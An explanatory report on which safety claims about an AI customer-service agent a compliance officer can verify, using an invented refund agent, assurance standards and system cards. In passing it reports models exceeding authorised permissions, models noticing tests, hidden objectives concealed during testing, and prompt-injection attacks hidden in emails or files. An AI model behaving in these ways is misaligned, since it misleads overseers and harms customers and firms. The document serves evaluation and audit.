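# What Safety Claims a Compliance Officer Can Verify About an AI Agent

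## The claims a compliance officer is asked to accept

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as sending email or issuing refunds. Companies that sell agents, and the labs that build their models, make safety claims in documentation, answers to purchasing questionnaires and incident reports. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives some typical examples: a person approves every external email, the log contains every action, and an evaluation shows that the agent is safe to deploy. At the buying firm, a compliance officer often has to decide whether to rely on these claims. Compliance officers keep a firm within the law and its own rules, and few have studied machine learning.

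The refund agent is an invented example of a customer service agent that an online retailer plans to buy. It will handle 40,000 conversations a month. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, writes a reply and can refund up to $200 without approval. Staff must approve larger refunds. The vendor pays an AI laboratory for access to the language model inside the agent rather than training its own. The retailer writes the refund policy that goes into the agent's instructions and connects the agent to its order database and payment system. The compliance officer must sign an approval before launch. The officer has the vendor's brochure, which describes the agent as safe and aligned, and the laboratory's system card, a published report on the model's capabilities, tests and known risks.

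### Why the deployment is the thing to judge

Definitions of "agent" differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, does not choose one and instead includes only products that can work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things in the world through tools and cope with vague instructions. The refund agent is narrower than these products, since the Index excludes agents for a single line of work. This helps the officer because a narrow agent has fewer ways to go wrong.

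The language model is one part of such a system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the model as the engine and uses "system" for the model together with its other components. In an agent, the main other component is the harness, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and data, offers it tools, and carries out or blocks the actions it proposes. The deployment is the whole system as the retailer uses it, with a specific model version, instructions, tools, permissions and surroundings.

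An agent's vulnerability to attack can depend heavily on its harness. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same language models in different harnesses. Each of its 128 test cases combined an ordinary job with a hostile instruction hidden in material the agent would meet while doing it, such as an email, a web page or a settings file. The researchers ran every case three times in a sealed environment with mock payments and messages. With the model GLM-5.2, the attack succeeded in 12.6% of runs in Nanobot, 23.8% in Hermes and 54.7% in OpenClaw. The harness also affected how models compared with each other. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about equally vulnerable in OpenClaw, but in Nanobot attacks succeeded three times as often on DeepSeek-V4-Pro as on GLM-5.2.

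So an officer who knew only the name of the model could misjudge the risk by a factor of four. A successful pilot would not have helped much either, because GLM-5.2 finished the ordinary job in more than 92% of runs in every harness. The percentages do not apply to the retailer, because every test case contained an attack, while most customers only want to know where their parcel is.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found a much smaller effect on average. Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks (standard sets of scored questions), both directly and inside each of three scaffolds, or harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers in total. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into pieces and sends them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. But some individual models' scores changed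 much more, and in opposite directions. On questions that test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Gringras scored answers to questions, while Bai and colleagues scored what agents did with tools while under attack. An agent that pays out money is closer to what Bai and colleagues tested. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) supports the same reading in another field, reporting that several harnesses for scientific work made at least one model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

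This makes it hard for the officer to tell who can vouch for the refund agent. Staufer and colleagues describe the problem in HubSpot's Breeze, a platform where businesses assemble agents from templates. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the businesses cannot inspect the model. In the retailer's case, the laboratory knows the model, the vendor knows the harness, and only the retailer knows its refund policy and how its payment system behaves.

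### What alignment research produces

The brochure's word "aligned" comes from research, where it describes a system that pursues what its developers and users intend. This is separate from what the system has permission to do. Suppose training had rewarded the refund agent for happy customers, and it therefore refunded everybody who complained. Its permissions would still limit each refund to $200, but the agent would be misaligned.

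AI safety researchers produce several kinds of evidence. Evaluations are tests with scored tasks. Red-team reports describe what happened when people, or other AI systems, tried to provoke bad behaviour. Interpretability findings are about the computation inside a model. Laboratories gather much of this evidence into system cards, which is how it reaches the compliance officer.

Most of the safety claims a compliance officer is asked to accept are about a model. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) distinguishes tests of model safety, which evaluate responses, from tests of agent safety, which evaluate a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. Tests of agents are scarce in public documents. Of the 30 products in the Index, whose cut-off was the end of 2025, four had a system card specific to the agent. For 25, the developers disclosed no internal safety results, and for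 23, Leon Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that many companies "tick the AI safety box" with work on the underlying model, but disclose little or nothing about the safety of the finished agent.

The results are also averages under test conditions, and changing those conditions can change the scores. Gringras reports that a model can score 90% on a bias benchmark and 99% on the same questions once the tester removes the multiple-choice options. Across benchmarks, the choice of format and the scoring method that goes with it moved scores by roughly 5 to 20 points. Some tests ask a model to describe its own behaviour, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that language models generally respond differently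 when asked what they would do about a jailbreak (a message written to get around their safeguards) than when they actually receive one. Some models also notice when they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann recount that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, saw Claude 4.6 remark so often on being in a test that the group would not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more would not be enough, because many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. For example, four of five exploratory findings in Gringras's study would have come out differently, some of them reversed, if the study had used a simple keyword rule to spot refusals instead of a language model as judge. A reader without training would not think to ask which method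 a system card relied on.

A system card still has some value to the officer. Casper and Mindermann note that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst a model can do. Bad results therefore deserve attention even from a reader who cannot follow the method. Good results are harder to use because, according to Casper and Mindermann, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour.

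### What a buyer, an underwriter, a regulator and a court need

The officer will not be the only reader of the vendor's claims, and other readers want different things from them.

A buyer decides before the agent has done any work for the firm. The retailer needs to know how the agent will behave with the retailer's customers and payment system, in terms plain enough to compare with a rival's offer. Brundage and colleagues expect independent audits to help, since firms without in-house expertise could share one assessment instead of each attempting its own. But their proposal covers the laboratories that develop the most capable models, not companies that only deploy or integrate them, and they say that particular uses need separate assessment.

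An insurance underwriter, who decides what to cover and at what price, cares about how often mistakes happen and how much they cost. If 1% of replies are wrong, and each conversation has one reply, the refund agent makes 400 mistakes a month. The underwriter wants to know how many of those cost money, how much they cost, and whether a 1% error rate means the same thing at the next customer. According to Brundage and colleagues, information of that quality is so rare that some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether.

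Regulators ask whether a firm met a duty. For example, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically. Zhao observes that the article does not specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true. Whether the Act's high-risk rules apply to an agent depends on how it is used, so the officer has to check that they apply before relying on them.

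A court usually examines one past incident. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a customer and the customer sues, an error rate of 1% does little to establish what happened in that conversation. The judge may also ask whether the retailer took reasonable care when it approved the agent. Brundage and colleagues point out that the standard of care for deploying advanced AI is unsettled, and that a credible independent assessment from before the harm would give the retailer some evidence of care. The officer therefore has a reason to keep the approval file in good order, however reliable the vendor's claims turn out to be.

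### Verification, assurance and access

Verification means checking a claim against evidence. An officer who tries to get a $201 refund from the agent and fails has done a little verification. Assurance is justified confidence that one party gives to another. Accountants have a precise version of this idea. Under the Australian auditing standard *Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), a practitioner gathers evidence to raise the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party". For the refund agent, the vendor is the responsible party and the officer is an intended user.

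Verification and assurance can each exist without much of the other. The vendor may have verified its agent carefully, but the officer gains little assurance if the evidence stays in the vendor's files. Likewise, the officer's own $201 test gives the insurer little assurance unless somebody recorded the date, the agent's version and the result.

How much an outsider can verify depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) supplies the usual vocabulary:

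- Outputs only, or black-box access: the outsider sends inputs and studies what comes back.
- Documents, or outside-the-box access: source code, training details, findings from internal tests and the like. A short model card, the older form of the system card, sits at the thin end.
- Partial internals, or grey-box access: a limited view of the model's workings, such as its intermediate reasoning.
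- Full internals, or white-box access: everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and the freedom to train it further.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, rank the levels in this order, weakest to strongest. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party evaluations today have access only to outputs. The ranking is a rough guide. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds time as a separate dimension, which makes sense because full access for an afternoon may be less useful than outputs for a month. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should have at least outputs, because they are concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. A document, by contrast, may describe last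 year's version. The argument holds for the refund agent only if the officer's test messages go to the deployment the retailer will run, with its instructions and its payment connection, and not to the vendor's demonstration copy.

The officer can probably get outputs from a trial and whatever documents the vendor chooses to hand over. This puts the officer in a weak position to answer questions about the model, and the scale measures only access to a model. But the retailer owns the order database and the payment system, so the officer can check which refunds went out, and for how much, in records that the laboratory has never seen.

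### Five kinds of claim

How the officer can use that access depends on the type of claim the vendor is making. Most claims from vendors and laboratories fall into five types.

| Kind of claim | What it is about | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | What the deployment is or is able to do | "It cannot refund more than $200." |
| Event | What happened in a period | "A person approved every refund above $200 in March." |
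| Rate | How often something happens | "Fewer than 1% of its replies are wrong." |
| Process | Whether an organisation followed a procedure | "We test each release before customers receive it." |
| Latent | The model's inner goals or dispositions | "It has no hidden objective." |

Configuration claims and event claims are easy to confuse. According to Zhao, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. The retailer's settings may include an approval step for large refunds, but that is not evidence that anybody approved anything in March. Before launch, the retailer has no events of its own, so any event claim in the vendor's folder concerns another customer's deployment.

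Neither one customer's wrong answer nor a week without complaints is enough to settle whether a rate claim such as "fewer than 1%" is true. A process claim, such as that the vendor tests every release, can be true even if the tests are bad, so the officer may learn little about the agent from it.

Latent claims are the hardest to verify. Seth and Sankarapu hold that behavioural evidence, meaning evidence from what a model says and does, is enough to show that a model has some capability or to put bounds on its bias, but not to show that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Lawmakers have begun to ask for evidence about latent properties anyway, though outsiders don't yet have the access they need to test for them.

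"Our agent is safe" is not one of the five kinds of claim. In Zhao's terms, it fails before anyone checks a record, because nobody has specified the policy, the scope, the records and who writes them, or the rule for deciding. Many vaguer phrases in a brochure could fit several kinds. "Human oversight of large refunds" might mean that an approval step exists, that staff used it on every refund above $200 last quarter, or that the vendor trains the people who approve refunds. Only the vendor knows which it meant, so the officer should get the answer in writing before looking at any evidence.

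## Rewriting a safety statement so that it can be checked

Suppose the vendor answers that "human oversight of large refunds" means that staff approve each one. The officer now knows that this is an event claim but still cannot check it, because the vendor has not specified which refunds count as large, which months it means or where the approvals would appear. Zhao offers a definition that fills these gaps. A claim about an agent is auditable when four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict:

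- Policy and version: the rule that the agent's actions have to meet, in a numbered or dated text.
- Actions and period: which of the agent's actions the claim covers, and between which dates.
- Records and writers: the records that would settle the claim, who or what writes each of them, and whether the checker can obtain them.
- Decision rule: which findings lead to which verdict.

The vendor's answer might become: "Every refund above $200 that the agent issued from 1 to 31 March had a staff member's approval before payment, as refund policy version 4 requires." The version matters because a retailer that lowers its threshold in mid-March has two policies that month, and a refund can comply with the first but not the second. The payment system records the refunds and the approval tool records the approvals, because the agent's own log would be weak evidence that staff approved them. If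 both sides agree on the decision rule before they see the results, neither can choose a rule to suit them.

### Three verdicts

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that a covered action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every covered action, and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the checker names the missing record.

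An unapproved refund of $250 on 9 March contradicts the claim, even if the payment records for the following week are lost. The claim is not supported by even a thousand approved refunds if the agent could have issued others that no record shows. If the approval tool lost its log for 9 March, the officer cannot determine whether the $250 refund contradicts the claim, because somebody may have approved it. The officer should still report the lost log as a separate fault.

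This rule does not suit rate claims, which need a threshold and a large enough sample.

A compliance officer cannot reach a verdict on "Our agent is safe", even with every log the vendor owns, without a policy to compare the logs with. An undecidable claim is better because a particular record would settle it.

Zhao has not tested the method. Its worked example is about an agent that sends external emails, and it uses invented records. The support for the method comes from its logic and from the older practice it borrows from.

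### What accountants ask first

That practice is the assurance engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets out the international rules for it in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the model for the Australian standard quoted earlier. ISAE 3000 is still current, and IAASB (2026) makes only narrow changes to it, for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

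Before accepting the work, the accountant or other practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable and expect to be able to obtain the evidence. If either condition is not met and nobody can fix this, the practitioner must decline the work unless the law requires it. In Zhao's version, the policy serves as the criteria and the records serve as the evidence.

Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them would reach reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by repeat purchases within three months. The same shop could do well on one measure and badly on the other. A claim that an agent is "safe"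 has the same problem, because safety could be measured in many more ways.

The practitioner also agrees on one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means reducing the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Its conclusion is stated positively, as an opinion that the firm complied. Limited assurance accepts a higher risk and involves less work, with the practitioner relying more on staff interviews and examining fewer transactions. Its conclusion is that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material failure. A vendor could call either one "independently assured", so the officer should check the wording of the conclusion to see which level was given.

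Asking for limited assurance, the lower level, does not solve the problem of a vague claim, because criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. Nor is a practitioner allowed to switch to limited assurance because they cannot get enough evidence.

Unlike Zhao's verdicts, an accountant's assurance opinion covers compliance "in all material respects", so one unapproved refund of $201 among thousands might not change it. The same refund would contradict the claim about March. An officer who accepts a few small lapses should write that tolerance into the decision rule.

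*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes engagements under this standard to assess whether a particular AI system kept to its mandate. Current practice falls well short of this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that their criteria varied widely. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

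### Six brochure statements, rewritten

The table rewrites six statements from the refund agent's brochure. It assumes that the retailer runs a pilot in March under version 4 of its refund policy.

| Brochure statement | Kind of claim | Rewritten version | What the rewriting leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is safe." | None as stated; event once rewritten | From 1 to 31 March, the agent issued no refund that policy version 4 forbids. Records: the payment system's log and the order database. One forbidden refund contradicts the claim. | Every other harm, such as revealing a customer's address |
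| "It is aligned with your values." | Latent as stated; rate once rewritten | In a random sample of March replies, at least 98% follow the retailer's service guide, version 2. Records: the message system's copies and two reviewers' score sheets. Only replies that both reviewers pass count. | Values missing from the guide; why the model behaves as it does |
| "It never refunds more than $200." | Configuration | On 1 March, the payment system rejects any refund request above $200 from the agent that lacks staff approval. Records: the payment team's export of the settings and the system's log of test requests. The settings must impose the limit, and one accepted test request contradicts the claim. | Several smaller refunds on one order; store credit; later changes to the settings |
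| "A person approves every refund above $50." | Event | Every refund above $50 that the agent issued from 1 to 31 March had a signed-in staff member's approval, for that order and amount, before payment. Records: the payment log and the approval tool's log. Zhao's three verdicts apply. | Whether the approver read the case or understood it |
| "It resists 99% of attacks." | Rate | In a March test of the retailer's deployment with attack set version 3, at most 1% of attempts of each type produced a forbidden refund. Records: an outside tester's log and the test payment log. | Attacks outside the set; attackers who adapt; harm other than refunds |
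| "It has no hidden goals." | Latent as stated; process once rewritten | Before release, the laboratory ran the tests for hidden objectives listed in its system card on this model version, and none was positive. Records: the laboratory's dated test reports. A missing test or a positive result contradicts the claim. | Whether the model has a hidden goal |

Rewriting the statement can reveal a problem before the officer opens a log. The retailer plans to let the agent refund up to $200 without approval, so the brochure's statement about $50 would be false once the agent made an unapproved refund above that amount. The vendor may be describing its default settings or another customer's. The retailer can lower its threshold to $50 or remove the statement from the file, but it should not rely on the statement as it stands.

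The $200 limit applies to each refund, so an agent could issue five $200 refunds on a single order without exceeding it. If the retailer is concerned about the total, the policy also needs a limit per order or per customer.

The 99% figure depends on what the vendor counts as an attack and as resistance. An agent that refused every request would resist 100% of attacks, so the officer should also ask what share of ordinary requests the agent completed during the same test. An overall figure can also hide wide variation. Zhao describes a set of rules for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. The rules scored 0.654 out of 1 overall, compared with 0.601 for flagging every agent, but their score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the test cases came from.

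Undefined rates have already caused legal trouble. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading output. Both limits are the same, so a buyer would need the definitions to know how the two rates differ. The Texas attorney general called the metrics "likely inaccurate", according to Healthcare Dive, while the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The settlement requires the company to disclose the meaning of any such metric it advertises (Troutman Pepper, 2024).

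### Rules that turn on meaning

Suppose the brochure also promises that the agent "gives no misleading advice". A payment log cannot show whether that is true, and Zhao leaves such rules outside the method. Somebody has to read the replies and judge them, and two careful readers may disagree.

Reviewers disagree about whether an agent complied with a policy more often than an officer might expect. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested airline and retail customer service agents with simulated customers. Im and a colleague separately judged 120 of the conversations against the written policy. In 65% of cases, they agreed on whether the agent had complied. After meeting to clarify the criterion, they judged again and agreed in 74%.

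Even 74% flatters them, because two people who call most conversations compliant will often agree by luck. Researchers correct for this with a measure called kappa, which *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives in this form:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of cases on which the reviewers agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Im's second round had a kappa of 0.306, which implies that the reviewers would have agreed by chance in about 63% of cases.

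A rubric, or written scoring guide, can help by replacing one broad question with several narrow ones. For the refund agent, raters might check separately whether the reply gives a return deadline that differs from policy version 4, omits an exception that applies to the customer's order, or promises a refund that only staff can approve. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of an assistant that answers students' policy questions, found higher agreement on a narrower question. On a measure similar to kappa, agreement among three raters was 0.894 on whether answers were grounded in the source documents and 0.687 on whether they were correct. Worked examples also help. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), outside raters given worked examples came close to the authors' own level of agreement, and agreement was highest on the most concrete criterion.

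But a narrow question can leave out something important. A reply may take every word from the refund policy and still mislead a customer by omitting the exception for sale items. Im's clarified criterion had a similar limitation, since it counted a conversation as compliant if the final outcome was compliant, even when the agent had made missteps and corrected them along the way.

Reviewers will disagree to some extent whatever rubric they use. In *MA-Bench* (2026), experts judging operational plans reached a kappa of only 0.42. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), clinicians who regraded their own earlier cases gave the same grade 75.8% of the time on average. If reviewers cannot consistently reproduce their own judgements, a vendor's claim that 99% of replies are not misleading is more precise than the method behind it.

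Agreement between reviewers is hard to measure when problems are rare. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) explains that kappa becomes uninformative when nearly every case falls into one category, as a good customer service agent's replies should. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 replies and each marks ten as misleading. If they mark ten different replies each, they still agree on 98% of the replies, and kappa is about zero. If they mark five of the same replies, agreement rises only to 99%, but kappa rises to about 0.5. The officer learns more by asking how many of the marked replies both reviewers marked.

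Replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge makes the verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Im's main judge, a small model from 2025, gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of cases. But it passed at least 10 of the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that did not qualify. A much newer model, given the policy, caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human reviewers considered fully correct. A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred caught all 11 and failed only two of the 55, but it could not check whether a permitted change was the right one.

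The same difficulty affects "aligned with your values", even when the values are written down at length. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used three AI judges to check responses against OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. The judges' agreement (kappa) was 0.42, largely because they interpreted the specification's principles differently. The study used questions that set one value against another, so everyday refund queries should be easier to judge. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' specifications, found that two AI judges' scores for the same model on the same specification could differ by more than 0.09.

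Im recommends turning each policy clause into a check on individual events where possible and separating out whatever remains open to interpretation. For the refund agent, software can compare the deadlines and amounts in replies with the policy. People can review the rest, and the officer can report their result as a rate, along with the rubric and the number of replies on which the reviewers disagreed.

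### The objection that the buyer asked for something else

The retailer wanted to know whether the agent was safe, but the officer's finding covers only refunds in March. A critic could say that the rewriting replaced the important question with an easy one. A vendor that rewrites the statement itself also has a strong incentive to choose a version it knows it will pass.

Accountants have long faced this problem. The IAASB permits an engagement on one part of a subject if suitable criteria exist only for that part, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the whole. It tells practitioners to consider whether a firm is leaving out more significant activities with worse results. Criteria written for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they produce a misleading report, and the engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to choose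 the criteria. The retailer should therefore do the rewriting itself, starting with the losses it fears most, and let the vendor comment.

People may still read the narrow finding too broadly. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, observes that they do this with status words, taking "accepted" to mean "true", and proposes that every decision record include what the status does not establish. The table's last column provides this information, but it helps only if somebody reads it. When Brandes tested an existing format for such records, the automatic check accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all blank.

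With those precautions, the objection is much weaker for claims about refunds. The retailer loses no evidence by narrowing the broad statement, because that statement could never be checked. A few narrow claims about amounts, approvals and totals can cover most of the ways the agent could lose the retailer money. They do not establish that the agent is safe, because the retailer can only list the harms it has thought of.

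The reply is weakest for hidden goals, because clean test results don't settle whether the agent has any. The officer should record the finding about the laboratory's tests separately, in its own wording, and leave the brochure's statement marked as unverified.

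## Identifying the agent from model cards and system cards

Before looking at any results, the officer should check whether the agent in use is the one that was documented and tested. A precise claim about refunds in March is of little use if the evidence for it comes from a different agent. For example, the retailer may be running this month's version of the refund agent, while the vendor's test report describes last year's version and the laboratory's system card describes a model with no payment tool.

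Zhao treats the match between an agent and its documentation as a separate claim and verifies it by comparing identifiers. The records of actual runs, not just a settings page, must show the same model, tool definitions and controls as the documentation in force at the time.

### Six things to match

For the refund agent, the instructions belong on the list too, because they contain the retailer's refund policy.

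| Item | What to record | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact version that answered each conversation, not just the family name | The vendor, from its log of calls to the laboratory |
| Instructions | The vendor's standing instructions and refund policy version 4 | The vendor for its own text, the retailer for the policy |
| Tool definitions | The name, description and inputs of each tool, such as the one that issues refunds | The vendor |
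| Permissions | What the agent's account can do in the payment system and order database | The retailer's own teams |
| Approval settings | The $200 threshold and the list of staff who may approve | Whoever runs the approval tool |
| Filters | Which filters screen messages and replies, and what happens when one triggers | The laboratory and the vendor, each for its own |

Nobody holds all six, so the officer has to assemble the list. The vendor may refuse to share its instructions because they are confidential, but it can offer a hash instead. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if any character in the text changes. If the hash is the same in March and April, the officer has some evidence that the instructions are too, but this evidence is limited because the vendor computes the hash.

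### From model cards to system cards

Model documentation was much shorter at first. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a brief document that gives a model's version, intended uses and test results for different groups of people. Their examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a classifier of toxic comments. Each model did one job, so its card could give a buyer a fair idea of how a product built on the model would behave.

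Laboratories now write far longer cards, about models with thousands of uses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reaches its tenth chapter on page 71, after chapters on jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment. The "system" in the name means OpenAI's model and the safeguards around it, not the retailer's instructions or payment connection.

Cards also change after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and had a changelog by 11 June. Some edits fixed spelling, and one corrected figures that had "Mythos" in place of "Fable". But Anthropic also rewrote its description of one safeguard, which now hands the request to an Opus model when it triggers, and deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version. An officer who filed the card on the first day would have the wrong entry in the filters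 row. The file should give the card's date as well as its title.

### What NIST's draft asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a common format for AI documentation. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (NIST AI 300-1; Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for documenting datasets and models. It is an initial draft from July 2026, and its use is voluntary. NIST took comments until 16 September and may revise the draft only once more before passing it to standards bodies.

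The model template requires only one of its eight main fields, the information that identifies the model. This information must let a reader determine whether a given model is the one in the document, which is the officer's question about the first row of the table. A more detailed default profile recommends a version identifier and a release date for any model that outsiders can use, along with a policy on how the developer tracks changes. A log of those changes is optional. The profile also requires the document to have its own version identifier, which would help with cards that change two days after publication.

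The template helps much less with the other five rows. Amironesei and Dunietz define the model as only its architecture and parameters, so their template excludes even a filter that the laboratory always runs alongside it. They leave whole systems to future work because documentation practices there are less mature, and they found no principled way to include some components but not others. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on systems in its comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

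The omission is serious for a buyer, although NIST's caution is understandable, since a premature standard could fix the wrong fields in place. Zhao notes that approval gates have no defined field and proposes one for whatever decides whether a model's requested action takes effect. The retailer does not have to wait for that field, because the draft lets any interested party write a profile with extra fields. The retailer could write one for the remaining rows and ask its vendors to fill it in.

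### Sorting the statements in a current card

Suppose the vendor's log shows that the refund agent runs on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card section by section. The table sorts six of the topics it covers.

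| Subject in the card | Kind of claim | Could the retailer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards | Configuration | In part. It can see whether Fable declines a restricted request, but it cannot compare the weights |
| In a biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible within 16 hours without the model | Event | No. Anthropic holds the records |
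| How well the model resists prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads) | Rate | Not Anthropic's result, but it can run similar attacks on its own deployment |
| The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model | Process | In part, by asking the institute or reading what it has published |
| The model stays below Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk | None until the rule is explicit | No |
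| Risk from misalignment is low | Latent | No |

The biology threshold has the same fault as the brochures in the previous section. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without a decision rule, an outsider can find the judgement sensible but cannot show that it is right or wrong. On misalignment, Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the "low" rating. This informed second opinion has some value to the officer, but it does not verify the rating.

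The prompt injection row is the most useful for the retailer, though the retailer's own test would be better evidence than the card. Most of the other rows have little to do with refunds.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. The rating describes how much the model could do in cybersecurity, including for an attacker, so a compliance officer can't use it to judge how easily a customer could trick a refund agent built on the model.

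Rates in launch announcements need similar care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards". Before comparing the figures, a buyer should ask whether Astra also ran without those safeguards, how many cases there were and which tools the models had.

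OpenAI also says it has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers run Astra with tools. This configuration claim would matter for an agent that pays out money, but the retailer has no record that would show the monitor running.

### Why a result for the model may not carry over

Laboratories sometimes apply a result from one configuration to another. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5, found a low level of misaligned behaviour, and inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is fair for the weights, but the product a customer gets also depends on its safeguards, which can change the results considerably.

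A reader who knows only the name "GPT-6.2 Astra" cannot tell which results in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) apply to the product on sale. SecureBio, an outside testing group, received several variants of the model built on the same checkpoint, or saved state of the weights, but with different safeguards. In one test, it asked them for help evading screening, a control against biological misuse. Variants with the full production safeguards refused every request, but an early variant with the outer filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

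A filter can change which model answers. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's reading of the Fable 5.1 card, the safeguards pass some requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on that fallback. Safeguards against cyber misuse also interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, lowering Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Refund requests should rarely set off a cybersecurity filter, but the officer should still find out which model is the fallback and list it in the table.

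Adding tools makes the deployment differ more from the one the card describes. If a model that misquotes the refund policy also has a refund tool, it can act on its mistake and pay out $200. A tool that opens customers' emails exposes the model to text written by strangers, which may include hostile instructions. The model also decides when to use a tool partly from the tool's written description, so rewording that description can change the agent's behaviour even if the code stays the same. The harness tests by Bai and colleagues show how large an effect a model's surroundings can have. Zhao accordingly lists transfer to a new deployment among the things an evaluation record can't establish.

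### What developers disclose

The officer could skip much of this work if developers documented whole agents, but few do. Staufer and colleagues compiled the AI Agent Index from public sources and correspondence with developers, and seldom found a system card for the agent itself.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 13 model developers on 100 indicators, covering matters such as training data, computing power and use after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers changed some indicators and added companies between editions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

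A company can score high by disclosing a lot, even if its model is unsafe. Neither survey is likely to help with the refund agent's vendor, which doesn't train its own model and sells an agent for only one kind of work.

### Transparency reports and their redactions

Both surveys describe the market in 2025, before the law required the largest American laboratories to publish safety information. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the two laws as very similar. Large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must publish transparency reports and a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send state officials their assessments of those risks and reports of critical safety incidents. Penalties for a first violation can reach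 $1 million.

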